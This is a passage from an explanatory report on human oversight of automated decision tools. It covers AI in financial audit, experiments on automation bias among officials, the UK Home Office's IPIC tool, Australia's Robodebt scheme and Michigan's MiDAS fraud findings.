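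A search that flags nothing may not be enough. Even if every invoice matches a shipping record, both may come from the company's own system, and someone who invented a sale could also have invented the shipment. The auditor may therefore also need to examine a sample of customers' purchase orders and payments.

Audit evidence must be relevant and reliable. Auditors must test the accuracy and completeness of data the company produced, or test the controls that protect the data. When the company passes on electronic information it received from others, such as a customer's order, auditors must learn where it came from and how the company processed it, and then either check whether the company changed it or test the relevant controls. The Center for Audit Quality told the US securities regulator that it was concerned about the final wording of this requirement (*Comment Letter to the SEC re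 Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*, 2024). In 2025, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) issued a policy statement on implementing it.

An auditor can use one analysis for several purposes, but it has to achieve each of them. For example, a search of payments to new suppliers may show her where fraud is likely. To use the same search as evidence that the expenses were real, she must also test them with a procedure such as matching each payment to an approved order and an invoice. Asking management is not enough to support a conclusion.

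### Certified tools with unknown results

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and maintain their automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) is based on answers the firms gave in 2024, so their practices may have changed since.

All six firms had a process for certifying tools before audit teams used them across many audits. The firms tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result or reviewing its code. But some firms had no formal written policy, and some older tools had never gone through the process. Only two firms' certification forms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations. The others said they explained limitations through training or guidance where relevant.

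Most firms recertified a tool only after a change, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice that it needed recertification. Two firms asked that person to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. A tool can become less suitable even if nobody alters it, because companies change how they record transactions. Ukraine's procurement indicators went wrong in a similar way when the code was not updated to match a change in the law.

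None of the six firms formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. They therefore had evidence that the tools worked as designed, but much less evidence that using them improved audits. A firm could start by recording which flags led to a correction in the accounts. It would also need to test a random sample of unflagged items, because a record of flags alone would suffer from selective verification.

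The firms were already using machine learning to search journal entries and sales for unusual patterns. They acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the particular risks of machine learning, and the FRC urged them to make the necessary changes as soon as possible.

### An unusual entry that was correct

The Financial Reporting Council's guidance *AI in audit* (2025) gives an invented example of a firm auditing a listed retailer. The firm's software uses an AI model to score how unusual each journal entry looks. It also applies fixed rules, because the model might miss suspicious entries that are common. If someone regularly posts sales to the wrong account, for example, those entries no longer look unusual.

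The firm sets a threshold on the combined score. An entry that breaks one rule or looks only slightly odd may fall below it. Auditors must follow up every entry above it and consider whether it makes sense that the model rated the entry as unusual. The tool shows which features contributed most to the model's rating.

In the example, that last duty changes the outcome. The model flags several entries because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of posting, but the auditors find the amounts correct. Suppose, for illustration, that ten late-night entries are labelled "refund", seven for £10,000 and three for £50. The model flags the three small ones because they differ from the majority. If £50 is a normal refund, the seven large entries need explaining instead.

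The auditors in the FRC example examine the unflagged entries and discover that the company described these entries incorrectly, although the transactions were genuine. They would have missed this if they had only cleared each flagged entry. A false alarm can therefore help auditors find what the tool overlooked, but only if someone asks why it happened.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers AI that generates text or carries out tasks with some independence. It distinguishes three risks. The output may be wrong, the auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's method may breach auditing standards even if the tool and the auditor both do what it requires. An auditor might misuse a correct output by, for instance, mistaking an accurate summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything important in them.

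Such tools can suppress warnings as well as produce them. If software summarises a year of board minutes and leaves out a dispute with a major customer, no flag appears and the auditor may never open the minutes. Requiring a person to approve the summary does not solve this unless that person checks at least part of it against the minutes.

The guidance relies on careful design, certification, staff training and human review, and leaves the balance between them to professional judgement. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes in its summary that reviewers should be competent enough to spot deficiencies and alert to automation bias. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* quotes a critic, Clark, who was disappointed that the guidance covers automation bias in a single paragraph and worried about its long-term effect on professional judgement. The FRC's *Innovative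 new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that firms remain accountable for the quality of their audits whichever tools they use.

### From a hypothetical bank to a paying client

The loan-loss experiment isolates the effect of the source well, because participants received the same evidence in the same words. But real audits differ from the experiment in ways that could strengthen or weaken that effect, and the experiment cannot show whether it would be stronger or weaker in practice.

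Client pressure could affect how auditors weigh a machine's estimate against a respected colleague's. A bank's finance director who dislikes an adjustment can argue about it for weeks, and the audit firm may want to keep the client. If the machine's estimate is easier to dismiss, pressure could widen the gap in how much weight auditors give the two. It could also narrow the gap, if auditors under enough pressure discounted both.

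Reviewers might correct the aversion. Audit seniors usually don't make the final decision on a large adjustment, since managers and partners review their work. US standards also require records that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand. A senior who has to write down why she set aside her firm's evidence may consider that evidence more carefully. But a reviewer who shares her distrust of AI would probably accept a weak reason, and one who sees only a small proposed adjustment may not realise how large it could have been.

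The two sources would also differ more in practice than they did on paper. An auditor can phone a human specialist, ask how he valued an empty office block and take him to the meeting with the client. An AI system may provide only a list of the factors that influenced its estimate. Auditors who give more weight to the specialist could then be responding sensibly to better explanations rather than showing algorithm aversion.

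Auditors have also become more familiar with AI since the experiment. Experience could reduce their aversion, or replace it with automation bias if the tools are usually right and checking them is tedious. The early result is therefore weak evidence of how auditors treat these tools in 2026.

An audit firm could test this on its own work. For a set of bank audits, it could have both its specialists and its AI system estimate the allowance. It could then randomize which estimate the audit team sees first, and record the adjustment the team proposed, the amount left after review and the amount the bank accepted. Comparing these figures would show at which stage the source of the estimate made a difference. Later losses on the loans would also help indicate which estimate deserved more weight, although a recession could make even a careful estimate look too low.

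## Civil servants and the source of advice

In the loan-loss experiment, auditors gave the same evidence less weight when it came from AI. Dutch experiments that gave civil servants and others identical advice from a machine or a human found no such difference. In some studies, whether the advice matched what people already believed mattered more than its source. Office rules can also matter, because an official who has to explain rejecting a recommendation, but not accepting one, has a reason to accept it.

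### A prediction about a teacher

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants assessed teachers with the help of performance predictions that contradicted the other evidence they had. The researchers told some participants that the predictions came from an algorithm and others that they came from a human expert.

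| Study | Participants | Did people follow the algorithm more than the human expert? | Did people follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | no evidence of this | not tested |
| 2 | 904 | no evidence of this | yes, whichever source it came from |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | no evidence of this | no evidence of this |

The second study varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice.

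Civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third study differed from the second in its participants as well as its date. Civil servants may always have resisted the stereotype better than other people, or the second study's result may have been partly due to chance.

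The test for automation bias was also narrow, because it only measured whether participants followed an algorithm more often than an expert when other evidence contradicted the prediction. If 60 percent had followed the prediction in both cases, the study would have found no automation bias, even though most people had ignored good evidence. The results suggest that calling advice algorithmic does not make it more persuasive, but they don't show that officials check advice well.

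### Police officers and the escape route

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers faced a more realistic task. Each officer read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

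The researchers varied whether the recommendation fitted or went against officers' professional intuition, and whether it came with an explanation. Each explanation was a short statement, in everyday language, of why the system recommended one location over the other.

Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no detectable effect on trust. The experiment had only 294 responses and could have missed a small effect, but it gives little reason to expect that a good explanation will change an experienced officer's mind.

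Selten and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. However, it can be sensible to trust a recommendation more when it matches one's own judgement. Suppose an officer picks the right location 80 percent of the time, the system does so 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right in about 90 percent of cases (0.56 out of 0.62). When they disagree, the officer is right in about 63 percent (0.24 out of 0.38), so she should stick with her own choice.

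If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the officer should instead defer to it when they disagree, because it is right in 69 percent of those cases. Sticking to her own judgement is a mistake only when she has good reason to think the system is better. To tell confirmation bias from good sense, a researcher would have to give officers an accurate record of both success rates and see whether they still refused to defer to the system.

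Even when officials have good reason to follow a triage tool only if it confirms their suspicions, the habit is a problem for an oversight body. The tool is most useful when it points to a file the official would have left alone. Used only for confirmation, it adds confidence but few new cases. Boston's restaurant inspectors may have behaved this way when they passed over recommended restaurants that did not fit their rules of thumb.

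Better explanations did not solve the problem in a later experiment either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and members of the public. No version helped people match their trust to what the system deserved. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, so an agency that measured only whether its staff found the explanations reassuring would have mistaken it for a success.

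### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Two newer experiments are much larger, but neither studies an oversight body. One used paid online workers and the other used admissions officers at a university.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI", and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the participants also had to enter the correct figure when they marked one incorrect.

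People who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for people who only marked errors, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The abstract emphasizes the missed errors, which makes requiring corrections sound more harmful than it was in this task.

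Whether extra work does harm depends on how often the suggestions are right. Suppose it makes people wrongly reject 4 percentage points fewer of the correct suggestions and wrongly accept 3 points more of the incorrect ones. Then

change in accuracy = share correct × 4 − share incorrect × 3.

In the seven tables that counted towards the results, three suggestions were correct and four were wrong, so the two effects would cancel. Accuracy would rise by 3.3 points with a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, but fall by about 2 points with a triage tool whose flags are right 15 percent of the time, which is quite normal when violations are rare. Making suggestions harder to reject therefore does the most damage when most of them are wrong.

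Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, but this did not affect how people treated the rest. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy either, though it may have been too small or seemed too hard to win.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had completed a survey a week earlier, sceptics of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, an agency that picks a tool's keenest users to check its output may be picking people who miss more errors.

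### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions by experienced staff. A highly selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models in the same way but trained them on data from different years. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

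This design avoids the ethical problem of deliberately giving some applicants a bad score, because both scores were defensible. If officers relied heavily on the score they saw, applicants would do better when it happened to be the higher of their two scores.

Applicants did slightly better when officers saw the higher score, but the difference could easily have been chance. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, about 4.4 percent got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. Because so few applicants got in, an effect at the top of that range would raise the chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment rules out that officers simply follow the score, but not that the score influences them enough to matter to an applicant.

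Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but that would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models predicted admission from the university's past decisions.

The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus and never used it as a cut-off. The experiment recorded who got in but not which files officers read first or longest. A score could strongly influence what officials look at first but have almost no influence on their final decision, as the Internal Revenue Service intends for some of its models.

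Evidence from other settings is less reassuring. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a reform set a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges departed from the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Letting officials override a tool can therefore introduce their own mistakes as well as correct the tool's. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

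### The Home Office and IPIC

The UK Home Office has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. According to Privacy International's 2024 article *Automating the hostile environment*, IPIC flags migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Caseworkers decide whether to accept the tool's recommendations.

Privacy International, a campaign group, made freedom of information requests for a year before it received documents about IPIC. Those it has published in *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include a data protection assessment, reference manuals for managers and caseworkers, and a training guide. Several have passages blacked out.

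*UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that training materials require caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Similarly, lawyers said in a statement published by Privacy International that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations in their clients' cases without giving reasons.

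The duty to give reasons therefore appears to have been one-sided, at least on paper, but this does not prove that it changed decisions. A caseworker might accept a recommendation without comment because it was plainly right. These accounts give no acceptance rate, nor one for caseworkers who had to justify accepting as well as rejecting a recommendation. The tool was present in real case files. PPC Land reports that the law firm Duncan Lewis found references to IPIC in clients' records, including recommendations that cited barriers to removal and failed applications for emergency travel documents.

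The Home Office has defended IPIC as a rules-based system, not a form of AI that learns from data, and has said that a person remains responsible for each decision. In its decision notice, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK information law, repeats the department's description of IPIC as part of its Business Rules programme. But a caseworker saves the same time on paperwork by accepting a recommendation whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced it.

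There is a better defence of requiring officials to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, although the Home Office does not seem to have made it publicly. The people who maintain the rules can learn from these explanations where the rules go wrong. Having to explain each rejection also makes it harder for an official to override a recommendation out of prejudice, as some judges in Kentucky may have done. But nobody learns why officials accepted the other recommendations, which may also contain mistakes.

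The department withheld parts of the documents, arguing that disclosure could harm the operation of immigration controls. The ICO accepted this argument in November 2024 in *Home Office* (2024). That ruling concerned public disclosure and did not settle whether the tool's use of personal data was lawful.

Privacy International raised that second issue in a complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic tags. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from unlawfully using algorithms to recommend whether migrants should be deported. The ICO does not seem to have announced an outcome, and it is unclear whether the Home Office still uses IPIC in the same form or has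 changed the rule on explanations.

### Five minutes per rejection

A small amount of extra work can have a large effect when time is short. Suppose a caseworker has 360 minutes a day to deal with recommendations. Reading a file takes five minutes, and on the merits she would reject a quarter of the recommendations. Accepting takes no further time, but each rejection requires an explanation that takes another five minutes. After reading every file, she has time for

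rejections = (360 − 5 × number of files) / 5.

If she wants to reject more than that, she accepts the rest.

| Files a day | Minutes left after reading | Rejections on the merits | Rejections she has time for | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 80 | 14 | 16 | 75% |
| 60 | 60 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 64 | 40 | 16 | 8 | 88% |
| 68 | 20 | 17 | 4 | 94% |
| 72 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The rule does no harm when she has 56 files, but with 68 she accepts 13 recommendations a day that she thinks are wrong. A manager who saw an acceptance rate of 94 percent might conclude that the tool had improved and give each caseworker even more files.

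Shorter explanations help but do not remove the problem. If each explanation took two minutes, she could reject ten of the 68 recommendations. She would then accept 85 percent, still above the 75 percent she thinks right.

Real caseworkers have other ways to cope. They might skim the files, write shorter explanations or stay late. They might also save their explanations for the recommendations that would do the most harm. The figures illustrate how the pressure works but don't estimate its size at the Home Office. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, where nobody had a daily quota, the extra work had only a modest effect.

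### Reasons for both choices

The simplest remedy is to require caseworkers to give a reason for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. If both choices require a one-minute note, the caseworker spends six minutes on every file and finishes 60 a day, rejecting the 15 that she thinks are wrong. When 68 arrive, eight wait until the next day. Managers can then see the staff shortage as a backlog, rather than a rise in acceptances that they may mistake for accuracy.

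None of the experiments above tested this rule. Some evidence suggests that officials will take extra trouble to reject a bad recommendation. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, staff were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. It is unknown how many more errors they would have corrected without that requirement.

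Reasons for acceptance can easily become a formality. A caseworker can type "agree with recommendation" 60 times a day without explaining anything. The form could instead require one fact from the file that supports the decision and that the tool did not supply. This would take longer, so an agency would have to lower the daily quota or accept a backlog.

Beck and colleagues propose a different way to equalise the effort, in which one group judges whether the suggestions are right and another corrects those the first group rejects. In an immigration office, the caseworker would only mark a recommendation as wrong and a colleague would write the explanation, so accepting a recommendation would no longer save her time. However, the colleague would have to read the file too, so the office as a whole would save no time, and the explanation might miss the caseworker's real reason. The proposal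 follows from their results, but they did not test it.

### Judging the file before seeing the score

An agency could also hide the recommendation until the official has recorded her own view. This only partly works for a tool that selects files, because an official who opens a selected file already knows that the tool flagged it. Mixing in some unflagged files would hide which ones were flagged, and would also provide a comparison group, which most of the bodies in earlier sections lack.

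The main benefit of recording a caseworker's first view is that it shows which decisions the tool changed. Suppose her first view differs from the tool's recommendation in 30 of 100 files, and she then adopts the recommendation in 18 of those 30. A senior colleague can read the 18 files and judge whether the changes were improvements. Without a record of her first view, those files would look the same as the 70 in which she had agreed all along.

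In the police experiment, officers already favoured recommendations that matched their intuition. Writing that intuition down might make them defend it harder, so a measure intended to reduce automation bias could increase selective adherence. None of the experiments described here compared the two orders, so an agency should try both on randomly chosen files before it adopts one.

### Planted test cases

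The remaining option is to add files with a known error and see whether officials catch it. In an immigration office, a supervisor could copy a closed case, change the identifying details and attach a recommendation that ignores a pending appeal. The system would have to stop the test file before anyone acted on it.

Beck and colleagues mention planted items only as an idea for future research, but their experiment shows how much the results of such a test could depend on which errors are planted. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. Planting only typing errors would have made these reviewers look much more reliable than they were. An agency should therefore plant the errors that matter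 most in its work, such as a misapplied legal rule, even though they take longer to write.

Planted cases are better for testing an office than an individual. If a caseworker catches 16 of 20 errors, her true rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent, which is too wide for a fair appraisal. Across 50 caseworkers, the same 20 cases would produce 1,000 results, enough to show which kinds of error regularly get through. Running the test in quiet weeks and again in busy ones would show whether acceptances rise with the caseload, as they do in the invented example.

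## Automated findings in Australia, Michigan and Spain

A caseworker at the UK Home Office has to accept a tool's recommendation before it takes effect, even if the paperwork makes rejecting it harder. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan removed that step. Their software compared two sets of records, and a mismatch became a debt or a finding of fraud unless the person could show otherwise. Australia later cancelled the debts, and Michigan reversed about 70 percent of the findings it reviewed. Since 2022, Spain's labour inspectorate has also been able to use software to accuse employers, under rules that specify when an inspector must step in.

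### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australians on benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office. A scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used the employers' figures to look for errors in what people had declared.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had made the same comparison for years. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), looked at how the practice changed. According to its overview, which appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), DHS used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If the mismatch remained, the officer required the employer to give more specific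 payment information. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

Under Robodebt, staff no longer did most of the work that used to follow a flag. DHS sent the person a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, calculated an overpayment and raised a debt, to which DHS could add a 10 percent penalty. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters.

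The first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. That is about 289,000 a year, or 14 times as many as staff used to review. In September 2016, DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week.

The department expected the extra files to contain debts on the same scale as the old files. But staff had already reviewed the most suspicious mismatches for those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining flags were weaker and needed more checking than the earlier flags, but they received less.

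### A$26,000 spread over a year

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Australia's financial year starts in July, so her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software then calculates

averaged income per fortnight = reported income / number of fortnights in the period.

Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She truthfully declared no income while on benefits, but the averaging makes it look as if she hid A$13,000.

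Her debt depends on the benefit rules. For illustration, if the benefit were A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,200, and the 10 percent penalty would bring her debt to A$5,720.

Now suppose that a second person earned the same A$26,000 in the 13 fortnights when he was on benefits, and declared none of it.

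| | Worked, then claimed | Claimed while working |
|---|---|---|
| Income reported for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Real income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Income assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Overpayment found by averaging | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

The software treats the honest claimant and the dishonest one the same way and miscalculates both debts. Compliance officers used to ask for fortnightly payslips or the employer's pay records, the only evidence that could distinguish the two.

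Income averaging works for people with steady pay. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, explains that many people on benefits don't have steady pay. Students are particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The result could also depend on the dates an employer entered. If the woman's employer had reported that she worked from July to December, the software could have spread her pay over only those 13 fortnights, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

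People could be given a false debt even if they replied truthfully. Some logged on, saw the correct total for the year and confirmed it, without any warning that the software would then average it. According to DHS's figures, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system by 27 January 2017, had debts based on averaging.

### Warnings about the software

Lawyers, welfare groups and tribunal members all warned the government about averaging. These referrals concerned the software itself, and most of them were correct.

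| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which set benefits policy, doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced inaccurate debts | The government defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media |
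| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit averaging | DSS neither finalised the advice nor acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | DHS recalculated that debt in the hope of ending the case, and asked for a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached a similar conclusion | The government settled the next case and stopped relying on averaging alone |

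Tribunal decisions should have settled the matter much sooner. Some people won their appeals because the tribunal member held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The law required DSS's secretary to have due regard to such decisions when applying government policy, and the government could have appealed if it disagreed. DHS instead corrected the debt of the person who had appealed and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so claimants and their lawyers could not easily see that others had won with the same argument.

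The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government departments, investigated in early 2017 and asked DSS whether averaging was legal. DSS supplied new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 document and claimed that DHS had since changed the process to address the concerns raised in it. According to the Royal Commission, that claim was untrue. The Ombudsman's report in April left out the legal doubts and concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

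The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading DSS staff who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, and did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

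The Ombudsman gave the departments' explanation more weight than the document that contradicted it. It let the bodies under suspicion interpret the warning, as had happened at Stafford hospital. The Ombudsman would have been harder to mislead if its staff had run a small independent test. They could have taken 100 averaged debts at random, obtained fortnightly pay records from the employers and recalculated what each person owed.

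### The Amato case and the cost of Robodebt

DHS sent letters about Deanna Amato's A$2,754 debt to an old address, then seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which ran her case. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that the government conceded before the hearing that the debt, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful. In November 2019, the Federal Court made orders to that effect with both sides' consent.

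That same month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020, it agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people. According to the Royal Commission, the government wrote off a total of A$1.751 billion.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. Services Australia (formerly DHS) counts 56 recommendations and reports that the government accepted all of them at least in principle.

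The settlement of the first class action included A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. That averages A$280 each. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. With legal and other costs, the new settlement could reach A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the original budget package was supposed to save.

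The government plans to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August, the company that funded the class action went to the appeals court over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### How a wage mismatch became fraud in Michigan

The US state of Michigan went further than Australia by using software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Government Technology reports that it decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including some dating back to 2007.

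A mismatch could be innocent. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while on unemployment benefit. She had to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer had reported what she earned each week. If she earned $300 one week and $200 the next, for example, she would have reported $250 twice, which matches her employer's total but not its weekly figures. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

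By most accounts, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire after it found a mismatch, and recorded fraud if no answer came in time. A missing answer is weak evidence of fraud, because someone who has moved house or stopped checking an online account won't answer either. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014. Many therefore missed the deadline to appeal.

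A finding of fraud requires both an overpayment and an intention to deceive. Wage records may show an overpayment, but they contain almost nothing about intent. An investigator might ask Martin how she worked out her weekly pay and learn in five minutes that she had misunderstood the form.

A document published by the Maryland General Assembly describes a penalty for fraud of 400 percent of the amount in question. A person accused of taking $1,000 by fraud would owe $5,000, including repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

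### Error rates with and without an investigator

Michigan's first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud. The state's unemployment agency then extended the review and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017).

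| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency overturned 43,928 of the 62,784 findings, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The review excluded another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

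The investigators' work may not explain the whole difference between 85 and 44 percent, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to send to them. They may have received cases with larger sums or better evidence, in which the fraud finding was more likely to be right from the start.

The investigators could also have improved the figures by clearing innocent people, since cleared cases would not appear among the fraud findings. If the cases they received had been as weak as those the software decided alone, only 15 percent would have been correct. To end up with 22,589 findings of which 56 percent were correct, the investigators would then have needed to start with about 84,000 cases and clear about 62,000, even if they never cleared a guilty person. The agency's announcements mention no clearances on that scale, so the two groups of cases probably differed from the start.

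The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. In May 2017, the agency reported about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement and more than 20,000 that the computer had decided alone. Three months later, the first group had fallen to 22,589 and the second had risen to 40,195. The agency may have found that staff had done less in some cases than it first believed, but it did not explain the change.

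A reversal does not always mean the person was innocent, either. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the May figures, which cover 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5 percent of these, and in 72 percent of the reversals the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Robodebt made the same error on a larger scale. Someone who earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job appears to earn $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight in which she claims benefits.

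The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that method. The agency therefore reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of the people whose findings were reversed may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could no longer prove it. In August, the agency added that most people whose findings it had reversed had been overpaid without intending fraud.

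Even so, the comparison supports two conclusions. Software alone was very poor at identifying fraud, since an 85 percent reversal rate is bad by any plausible standard. An investigator's involvement was also not enough to make the findings reliable. Investigators who accepted averaged wages as evidence repeated the software's mistake, so nearly half of their cases failed too.

As a rough comparison, judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the agency's appealed decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, after it had stopped making automatic fraud decisions. People mostly appeal when they think they can win, so this figure probably overstates the error rate of the agency's human decisions.

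### Refunds and lawsuits in Michigan

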